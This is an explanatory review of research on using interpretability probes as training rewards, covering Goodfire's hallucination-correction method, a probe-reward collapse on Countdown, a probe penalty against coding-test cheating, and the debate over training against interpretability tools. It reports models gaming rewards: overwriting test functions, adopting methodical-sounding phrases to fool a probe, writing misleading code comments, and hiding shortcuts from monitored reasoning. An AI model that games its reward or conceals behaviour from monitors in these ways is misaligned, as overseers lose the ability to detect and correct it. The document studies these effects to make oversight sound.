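Prasad and colleagues had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the checkable claims and checked each one twice using web search. A label counted only if both checks agreed. Of almost five million claims, Gemini found support for 65%. It found no support for 23%, which count as false, and left the rest undecided.

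Two monitoring probes were trained on these labels. One finds where each claim starts and ends, and the other estimates the chance that the claim is false. When that estimate reaches 0.7, the policy receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. In one answer, for example, the policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked a deal between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then added that it didn't know of a blocked deal in that year and that the reader should check. The Commission blocked the deal in 2019, so Gemini graded this as a good retraction. To count as a correction, the response would have had to give the right year.

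Two more probes score the policy's retractions and corrections respectively. They were trained on about 628,000 attempts by the untrained model, each graded by Gemini using web search. Gemini judged 15% of the corrections successful, compared with 69% of the retractions.

The frozen original Gemma also checks the form of each attempt. Together, the checks and the probes set the reward:

| What the policy writes | Reward |
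|---|---|
| Illegible or badly formatted text | −0.2 |
| A vague reply, or one that mentions the grading | 0 |
| A specific correction | Probe's score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| A less specific correction | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| A specific retraction | 0.65 × (probe's score − λ), with the bracket kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |

Retracting is easier than correcting, so λ works as a charge on retractions. It rises when they exceed 40% of the policy's attempts:

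new λ = λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 70% of attempts are retractions, λ goes up by 0.06 at that step.

The rules reward correcting or retracting a claim, but not leaving it unchanged. Before training, Gemma left unchanged about 37% of the true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake, but the trained policy changed nearly all of them. An overseer can therefore learn nothing from whether the trained policy stands by a flagged claim. That choice may never have been very informative, because the untrained model also stood by 39% of the false claims in the data used to fit the probes.

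### What should stop the policy from fooling the probes

The main safeguard is frozen reading. After the policy writes a correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads it, and the probe scores the frozen copy's activations. The reward depends only on the policy's text, so the policy can't raise it just by changing its own activations.

Goodfire concludes in *Features as Rewards*, its announcement of the paper, that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't really show this, because the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the policy gets no reward for changing its own representations. It does test whether the policy finds text that misleads the frozen copy, as some policies did with Cundy and Gleave's frozen lie detector.

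A second safeguard is to keep the probes small. Prasad and colleagues argue that a full language model trained as a reward model can fit limited labels in many wrong ways, while a small probe on existing activations has fewer ways to do so. Their probes are still more complex than logistic regression. Three of them use attention to combine information from many tokens, and the one that finds claims is a four-layer transformer.

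The third safeguard is a set of checks on form, which multiply the probe's score by 1 or 0 for legibility and relevance. They block gibberish and empty replies, but they don't test truth, so a false correction that is fluent and specific passes all of them. Training also included a KL penalty with β = 0.02, but the current policy replaced the reference model every 192 updates, so in a run of 360 updates the penalty stopped penalising divergence from the original model about halfway through.

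### Where the 58% comes from

The headline result is that RLFR cut hallucinations by 58% on 999 test questions. This describes the trained policy running together with the probes, which flag claims and choose the best of 32 attempts to resolve each one. Averages over three training runs give this breakdown:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
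| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| With corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| After subtracting the claims it resolved | 7.4 | 58% |

Only the first 10 points would remain if a developer released the trained model without the probes. They are a side effect, because training rewarded only the corrections and retractions, not the original answers. The policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve this by claiming less.

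The next 35 points of the reduction come from inserting each correction or retraction into the answer before the policy continues. Later sentences then don't build on the mistake, and the policy may become more careful. Much of this gain is possible without RLFR. Goodfire found that inserting the untrained model's attempts in the same way gave a reduction of about 25 points, even though few of those attempts resolved the claim.

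Inserting a correction can also spread an error. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy wrongly added that it knew of no such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. Prasad and colleagues found similar failures in about 3% of answers.

The last 13 points are a net figure. The policy resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer, but it also changed 0.9 true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake, and Prasad and colleagues count each of those as a new error. Choosing among 32 attempts contributed little, since the total reduction works out at about 57% with a single attempt per claim.

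Training the same model to imitate graded examples did much worse. It cut false claims by 39% with the probes running and corrections inserted, but didn't improve the model's unaided answers. That comparison used only one run.

### Do the probes still work after training?

With corrections inserted, 85% of the monitor's flags on the trained policy were right (precision 0.85), but it missed 44% of the false claims (recall 0.56), or about four per answer.

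Training isn't the main reason for the monitor's misses. On ordinary answers without insertions, it caught about 62% of false claims before training and 61% after, and its precision fell from about 90% to 88%. After training, the probes read the policy's own activations, so those can't have changed very much. This is good evidence that a monitor can stay accurate through this kind of training, although neither of these two probes supplied the reward.

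The reward probes matter more here because the policy was trained against them. Prasad and colleagues had the trained policy write 32 attempts to fix each flagged claim, then used the probes to choose one. They ran the probes on the original model's activations and, separately, on the policy's own. They describe this as a test on a single seed, but their full results list three. With either set of activations, the chosen attempts resolved about 55% of the false claims that the monitor had caught, and the two results differed by less than one percentage point in every run.

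However, a probe that had become useless would have scored only about three points lower on this test, because a single attempt by the trained policy already succeeded 52% of the time. The same procedure on the untrained model's attempts raised success from 17% to 31%. After training, the 32 attempts may be too similar for choosing among them to help. Or the probes may no longer separate good attempts from bad ones, because training has already produced the features they detect. Measuring the reward probes' AUC on newly graded attempts would help distinguish these explanations.

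### The price of an outside anchor

Gemini's web searches are the outside anchor, and using them directly as the reward would have been expensive. Prasad and colleagues estimate about $344,000 in search fees for the first 300 updates, at 32,768 attempts per update and $35 per thousand searches. Computing the probe rewards cost about $3,800, roughly 90 times less. (Goodfire's announcement gives only $2,500, for all 360 updates.)

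The $3,800 excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 attempts. If each batch and each attempt took one paid search, those labels cost about $58,000. Even with that included, RLFR would be more than five times cheaper than using Gemini as the reward, and developers could reuse the labels for further runs.

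A cheaper alternative is to ask Gemma to rate its own corrections in words. When Prasad and colleagues used these ratings to choose among 256 attempts by the untrained model, they resolved 22% of flagged false claims, compared with 34% using the probes. In an earlier version of the project, they used such ratings as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more. They didn't repeat that run with the final method, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the results suggest that Gemma's activations contain information that its ratings don't, and that the probes needed Gemini's labels to extract it.

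Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools it had used to label the training data. Suppose it tends to mark true but obscure claims as false because a web search doesn't find them. The probes would learn to flag obscure claims, the policy would learn to retract them, and Gemini would count those retractions as successes. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time, but that comparison can't reveal Gemini's own mistakes.

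Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of Gemini's decisions by hand, with their own web searches, but they don't report an error rate. The shared grader is a smaller problem for detecting evasion, because Gemini reads the text and searches the web and doesn't use Gemma's activations. If the policy had learned to write bad corrections that exploited flaws specific to the probes, Gemini should have marked many of them as failures. Catching errors that Gemini and the probes share would require a second grader, or people checking a random sample of the final answers.

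### A correctness probe that failed as a reward

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) got the opposite result with more accurate labels. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check any answer exactly. They first trained the model with that program as the reward, then used the activations at the end of the model's reasoning to fit a logistic-regression probe that predicts whether its answer will be right.

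The probe had an AUC of 0.98 on problems outside its training data. Using it to choose among 16 responses raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. When the model answered only the roughly half of problems where the probe was most confident, 98% of its answers were right.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model for 100 updates with the probe's score as the only reward. Accuracy did not fall much in the first 30 updates. By the end, the average score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy during training had fallen from 57% to 32%. A second run, which started from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning, went wrong almost immediately.

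In the second run, the policy learned to sound methodical. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven stylistic markers, such as "step by step" and claims to have verified the result. In the model trained with the exact checker as the reward, 15% of responses contained at least three markers, and responses with more markers were correct more often. After training on the probe, every response contained at least three, and the markers were no longer related to correctness. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the policy answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

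They also tested whether training had changed how the model uses the probe's direction. Before training, adding that direction to the activations had no clear effect on accuracy. After the first run, it raised accuracy by eight points more than adding a random direction did. This could mean training had begun to connect the direction to the model's behaviour, but the test used only about 100 responses, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

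Three lighter uses kept the exact checker as the main source of reward:

- **Multiplying the two scores.** The checker gives a wrong answer at most 0.1, so even a perfect probe score can't make it pay. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone.
- **Selecting responses.** The model wrote eight responses per problem, and training used only the four that the probe rated highest. Accuracy was 59.8%, and the policy submitted half as many answers per response.
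- **Using the probe as a baseline.** The optimizer subtracts the average probe score of the other responses from each response's checked reward. A response can't improve its own reward by raising its own probe score. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this but didn't run the experiment.

Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant when counting one response per problem. These uses avoided the collapse, but all three need a reliable way to check answers, and developers would most want to use a probe as the reward when they have no such check. RLFR also multiplies the probe's score by other scores, but those measure only legibility and relevance, so they don't cap the reward for false answers in the same way.

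*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a related failure in robot control. Selecting actions by the model's internal features produced much higher feature scores than selecting them at random, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

### A probe penalty for cheating on coding tests

A probe can also be used to take reward away. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Aria Wong trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate loophole that let the model replace the function testing its code with one that always passed. Before training, the model tried this in about 0.1% of responses. After 200 updates of GRPO without a safeguard, it exploited the loophole in 79%.

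Wong fitted a logistic-regression probe to the original model's activations on honest and cheating code. A response that passed the tests earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and a response that the probe flagged lost 3 points. None of the three runs with this penalty learned to cheat. Each run produced roughly 51,000 responses, of which at most three were successful cheats.

The probe classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training, yet it did better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, which failed in one run out of three. Wong suggests that the probe may detect early signs of cheating. The kind of error probably matters too. The simulated monitor missed 10% of cheats at random, so the average reward for cheating was

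0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so cheating was still more rewarding. A probe that was less accurate overall could make cheating almost worthless if its mistakes were mostly false alarms. Raising the penalty to 4 points would lower the average reward for cheating under the simulated monitor to −0.1, but it would also increase the penalty for honest answers flagged by mistake.

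Dropping the flagged responses from training was less reliable than penalizing them, and the policy learned to cheat in one of the three runs with the probe. The probe also became less accurate early in that run. By the end, the policy's code contained more comments, including some that misdescribed what the code did, and these were also more common in the cheats that the probe missed. *Steering RL Training* treats this only as possible evasion. The filter also contributed to the failure because it removed over half of the responses, so the few cheats that got through had a large effect on each update.

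### Why the outcomes differed

| | RLFR | Countdown | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the probe's labels | Gemini with web search | Exact checker | Programming tests |
| Check on correctness during training | None | None | Tests with a loophole |
| Activations the probe read | Original model, frozen | Latest saved policy | Not specified |
| Outcome | Fewer false claims | Accuracy collapsed | No cheating with the penalty |

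Accurate labels aren't enough, since the Countdown probe was trained on perfect labels and failed, while Gemini's labels certainly contained some errors. The range of labelled examples may matter more. The Countdown probe's training data included few wrong answers that sounded methodical, so the probe could treat that style as a sign of correctness. The correction probe in RLFR was trained on hundreds of thousands of failed corrections, many presumably as fluent as the successful ones. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting right and wrong solutions in the same neutral style before fitting a probe, which would test this explanation directly.

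It's harder to tell how much frozen reading helped. Yeung and Ramaswamy call their reading model frozen, but they reloaded it from the latest saved policy each round, so it was effectively live with a short delay. But the policy in the second run fooled the probe mainly through its wording, which might have fooled a fully frozen model too. Neither group compared frozen with live reading while keeping everything else the same.

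The clearest difference is that Gemma could do what its trainers wanted more easily than the Countdown model could. Gemma can retract almost any claim by saying it isn't sure. After 60 updates, it resolved 53% of the false claims that the monitor caught, up from 17%, nearly all by retracting them. After 360 updates it resolved 52%, but about a third of those were corrections. The Countdown model was very small and had to get better at arithmetic to earn the reward as intended. Adding a few stock phrases was much easier.

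The coding policy could earn full reward by solving problems, and it almost never cheated at the start. If the probe catches the first few cheats, training never makes cheating common enough for the policy to discover which versions escape detection. This protection would be weaker for a model that already cheats often, or on problems it can't solve honestly. RLFR could have a similar problem if developers demanded corrections instead of retractions, because Gemma often doesn't know the right answer. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might still teach the policy to evade the probes.

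## Should interpretability tools be kept out of training?

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what a network is doing internally, from simple probes to systems that translate activations into text. Overseers hope to use them to detect deception that a model's words don't reveal. When Goodfire began using such tools to train models, critics objected that this would ruin the tools for detecting deception. By February 2026 the dispute had led Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to publish a defence of the research.

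### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes a model's thoughts better and partly makes its bad thoughts harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," as quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026).

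In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, proposes a rule that developers should train a model only on its output, not on what they learn by analysing how it produced that output. He argues that this analysis is how developers find out that the model is misbehaving. The rule covers the model's written reasoning as well as its activations.

Suppose a coding model solves half of its problems honestly and takes a shortcut on the other half, and a probe catches 95% of the shortcuts. Detected shortcuts then make up 47.5% of responses and undetected ones 2.5%. If training eliminates the detected shortcuts and leaves the ratio of honest solutions to undetected shortcuts unchanged, honest solutions rise to 95.2% of responses and undetected shortcuts to 4.8%. Shortcuts are then about a tenth as common as before, but the probe catches none of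 them.

The outcome is worse if a shortcut also earns more reward than honest work, for example because it passes tests that the model would otherwise fail. Suppose the difference in reward is 1 and β = 1, with the KL penalty measured from the start of each round. Each full update then multiplies the odds of an undetected shortcut over an honest solution by 2.72, and after three updates the two are equally common. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that reward combined with an imperfect monitor can favour violations that the monitor doesn't detect.

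Repeating the process makes this more likely. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the repeated process to natural selection. Training for new abilities keeps producing new bad behaviours, and training on interpretability removes only those that the tools detect. Over many rounds, the undetectable ones accumulate.

### Testing a model also selects what passes

The usual alternative is to treat interpretability as a test set, like the examples that machine-learning researchers keep out of training so they can test the model on them later. Developers would train the model without interpretability tools and use them only to examine it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* associates this plan with *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

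A test still exerts some selection once developers act on it. A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay that favours training on interpretability, gives a simple model. Each training run produces an aligned model, a misaligned one that the test catches, or a misaligned one that it misses, with probabilities p_a, p_c and p_u. If developers discard every model that fails and start again, the chance that the model they finally accept is misaligned is

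p_u / (1 − p_c)

With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, that is 14%. Now suppose that developers use the test in training instead, and that this turns a share x of the models that would have been caught into models that escape the test, and makes the rest aligned. The chance of accepting a misaligned model becomes p_u + x·p_c, which is lower than under the first policy only if

x < p_u / (1 − p_c)

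In this example, training on the test is safer only if it hides the problem in fewer than one in seven of those models. But discarding them requires an average of 1.4 complete training runs, which developers may be reluctant to pay for. The comparison also assumes that each run is independent of the last, but a second run on the same data may well fail in the same way. As the essay's author replies, a real model can also behave well in some situations and badly in others.

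The amount of selection also matters. A decision to discard a model uses one yes-or-no result, while a probe used as a reward may score tens of thousands of responses. Mowshowitz calls this optimization pressure precious and advises using it wisely, which suggests limiting its use more than banning it entirely.

Another comment on the essay describes a way to use a measure of cheating during training while weakening oversight very little. Developers watch the measure and stop training when it rises. They find the exercises that the model has learned to cheat on, fix them, and restart from a point before the cheating began. No update rewards the model for evading the measure, although undetected forms of cheating could still survive by chance.

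### The case for trying it

Nanda thinks some goals may be easier to specify from a model's internals than from its behaviour. For example, developers might want a model to behave well for the right reasons, and not only because it has noticed that someone is testing it. All training optimises a model against an imperfect measure of what developers want. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept this for behaviour but never for internals, and thinks experiments have to settle the question.

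Nanda thinks the result depends on what else the model could learn. If evading the tool is the only way to do well in training, the tool has to withstand all the pressure that training can apply. If there is an acceptable alternative that is only slightly harder to learn, a fairly weak intervention may be enough. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn just to write such code, or it could become malicious in general. Both fit the data, so blocking general malice may lead the model to learn just the coding behavior. But if the data required malice, training would keep pushing the model to get around the block.

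Goodfire builds its programme, called intentional design, on the same idea. Its example is a model trained on mathematics solutions written in the style of a pirate, which learns both the mathematics and the style. Goodfire wants to break each update into parts, label them by what they would teach, and keep only the useful ones. The company reports that deleting the pirate direction from each update doesn't work, because the model learns to express the style in another way. It says other algorithms do work, and calls the principle "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation computes how each weight should change). Critics reply that this requires labels for every part of an update that matters, because the model can also learn what the deleted parts would have taught from parts that nobody has understood.

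Nanda would also judge a method by its purpose. Using a model's internals to train it to write tidier code probably does little harm to a lie detector, but using them to train it not to cheat might affect how it represents deception in general.

The critics' main complaint is about the burden of proof. They expect companies to adopt any technique that appears to stop cheating, without first checking that the cheating hasn't become invisible. Nanda replied in February that leading laboratories were unlikely to use internals soon because doing so would complicate their training systems too much. Others thought that adding a probe's score to a reward would take an engineer a few days. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The talks make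 Goodfire's methods more likely to reach a leading laboratory, but they don't show that OpenAI plans to train on internals.

### Which is easier to change, the behaviour or the probe's reading?

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's argument but adds that a method might remove a great deal of misbehaviour while reducing interpretability only slightly. In the essay's example, a model writes 32 responses and an accurate probe flags 16 as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so an update that favours them mostly reinforces honesty. Reinforcement learning can only select among differences that already exist between responses, and few of these come from the probe's mistakes.

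This argument is convincing for the first updates. In the coding example above, honest solutions start out 20 times as common as undetected shortcuts. But the argument assumes that honesty and evasion are about equally easy to learn and equally well rewarded. If undetected shortcuts earn more reward, they can eventually outnumber honest solutions. The essay also concedes that the argument probably fails for a superintelligent model that reasons about how to defeat the probe.

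The essay is more pessimistic about differentiating through the probe. Cheating may depend on many parts of a network, while a linear probe reads one direction, so shifting the activations slightly is much easier than changing the behaviour. The essay ranks this method lowest, with a probe used as an ordinary reward above it and a reward probe that reads a frozen copy of the model, as in Goodfire's work on false claims, above that. The ranking is plausible, but Wehner and Fritz differentiated through their toxicity probes and the probes lost only a little accuracy. Nobody has compared all the methods on one task.

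A design by Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, is at the top of the ranking. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforward training on interpretability is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He makes an exception for tools good enough to catch every problematic thought, but he thinks such tools are unlikely.

Byrnes's counterexample is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to something inside the brain's learned model of the world, much as a probe would. Yet people usually still know that their friend is suffering. Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, with prediction errors changing beliefs and rewards changing desires, which Byrnes treats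 as scores attached to thoughts and plans. The reward depends on the beliefs but doesn't directly change them, so no update pushes the beliefs to become harder to read.

A system can still learn to avoid the alarm indirectly, much as someone who finds news of a famine distressing may stop reading it. Byrnes describes the equivalent for a deception probe in a footnote added soon after publication. If a system has one deceptive plan that triggers the alarm and another that doesn't, learning from prediction errors won't favour the second. But if the system tries the second plan by chance, the reward will make that plan more likely. The system could also reach it in stages, through plans that trigger the alarm less and less.

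Language models don't have this separation, because reward updates can change the weights that hold their knowledge. One suggestion in the comments is gradient routing, which restricts certain updates to chosen parts of a network. Rewards based on interpretability would then change only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

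### Is a reward model already a probe?

Defenders of this research also point out that developers have done something similar for years. A typical reward model has a linear readout on its last layer, which computes

reward = w·h + b

h again stands for the activations, and a logistic probe starts from the same sum. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes agrees that there is no sharp distinction between a network with a probe attached and a network with an extra output. If rewards from a linear readout destroyed interpretability, ordinary training on human preferences should already have destroyed it.

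The comparison weakens the view that a linear readout is dangerous in itself. It most closely matches Goodfire's frozen reader, since in both cases a separate network reads the policy's text and the policy's own activations don't affect the reward. It is much weaker evidence about a probe that reads the current policy, and no evidence about differentiating through such a probe.

Reward models and probes also serve different purposes. Developers usually train the whole reward model to predict people's preferences, so its activations change to suit that task. They use a probe to read activations that the network already uses, hoping to learn something that people can't judge from the text. If a policy learns to fool its reward model, developers get bad responses but can still investigate with a lie detector. They also lose that means of investigating if the policy learns to fool the detector.

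Experience with reward models also gives the critics some support. Some of Cundy and Gleave's policies learned to write lies that their reward model scored highly. Developers wouldn't normally treat a high score as proof that a policy is good if they had trained the policy to maximise that score, and they have no more reason to trust a probe used as a reward.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

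The closest evidence from a leading laboratory concerns written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised a model's reasoning for shortcuts. It cites the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise its models' written reasoning.

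Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that indicate cheating became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

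If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80, or only 10%. This probably doesn't fully explain the 61% drop. The model may also have discussed shortcuts more briefly, or stopped mentioning ones it considered and rejected.

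An overseer who read all the reasoning could therefore have caught 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. The reasoning was still useful, but someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

Google also examined a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning, and talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced talk about cheating, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra shortcuts, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

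### From written reasoning to activations

Google's result supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. Training made the signal look much better while the behaviour got worse, even though the training did not differentiate through a detector. A reward based on a probe could have the same effect when the probe's score is easier to change than the behaviour.

However, written reasoning is unusually easy to change through training. Reinforcement learning directly adjusts how likely the model is to write each word, so a model can learn to leave out an incriminating sentence. Activations are harder to change this way, because ordinary reinforcement learning on a probe's score favours some texts over others and shifts the activations for a given text only as a side effect.

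A model may also depend more on its activations than on what it writes. To exploit a faulty test, it has to represent something about the fault, even if it never writes about it. Hiding that information from every possible probe could make it harder for the model to use. But a model that stops writing about a shortcut may also represent it less clearly or for fewer tokens, so penalizing text about the shortcut could weaken a probe that nobody trained against.

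The other difference is that overseers can replace a probe. A new probe may find information that an old one misses, as it did after Wehner and Fritz's penalty, whereas no reader can recover a sentence that the model never wrote. In a case like Google's, overseers could use features of the solutions to identify shortcuts that the model didn't mention, then fit a new probe on those labels. Lies about a model's intentions might leave no such trace, in which case overseers would have no labels for a new probe.

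Nanda wrote in February that it wasn't yet clear whether interpretability was useful as a test, because no existing lie detector was trustworthy and Anthropic's use of interpretability tools in its safety reports was still experimental. If the tools didn't work, training on them would do little damage to oversight. That argument has become weaker. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for translating its models' internal activity into text, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

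Lindsey also explains that these monitors are becoming more important because overseers will have to rely more on activations as written reasoning becomes less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody yet knows whether training against a simple probe would also damage tools that translate activations into text. Nanda lists a closely related question as one that researchers still need to answer.

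### Keeping one measure untouched

Despite their disagreements, several of these writers accept a narrower rule, that developers may train on some internal signals if they keep an independent measure out of training. Critics of Goodfire object mainly to the lack of such a measure. Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend a monitor that is not used for labelling.

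In Goodfire's version, training would use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they have to run constantly. Testing could use tools that need more compute, because developers need to run them thoroughly only once before release. Candidates include an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and an AI agent with plenty of time to investigate the network.

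*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes keeping an old model in addition to a separate tool. Developers would evaluate the version from before any training on interpretability and trust the new version no more than the old one. They would also have to make the old version as widely available as the new one. This protects the evaluation, but testing the old version can't reveal a fault that the later training introduced.

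To keep a measure untouched, developers have to keep it out of model selection as well as the reward. If they train 20 versions and release the one that scores best on the reserved measure, they have selected for that score even though it never entered the loss. A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that every such measure eventually stops being useful as a test, once the model has learned all the general tricks that training on it could have taught. Developers might then as well use it in training, but they need another measure that still works to know when that point has come.

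It is also hard to show that two measures are independent. Suppose that two detectors each miss a share m of lies, and that the correlation between their misses is ρ. Among the lies that the first detector misses, the second misses

m + ρ(1 − m)

If two detectors each miss 10% of lies and their misses are unrelated, the second catches 90% of the lies the first misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, it catches 63%, and if the correlation is 1, it catches none. The lies that the first detector misses are the ones that matter, because training against that detector favours them.

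Researchers could estimate the correlation between the two detectors' errors from labelled examples. With 1,000 known lies, the first detector would miss about 100. The second would miss about 10 of those if the errors were unrelated, or 37 if the correlation were 0.3, which is an easy difference to see. But the estimate applies to lies the researchers already have, and training may produce new kinds that both detectors miss.

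Two detectors can share errors if, for example, they learned from the same labels or rely on the same assumption about how networks represent information. Goodfire acknowledges in a footnote that the most successful interpretability tools so far share such an assumption, which limits how different the tools used for training and testing can be. It is more hopeful about flexible tools such as activation oracles, which might detect representations that simpler tools can't.

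Researchers could check this more directly by training a model against one detector on a task where they can verify every answer, then testing whether a second detector still catches the violations that the first one misses. Deliberately flawed coding tests would suit this, because a program can identify each successful cheat. A good result would still leave some doubt about behaviours such as hidden long-term plans, for which nobody has verified answers.
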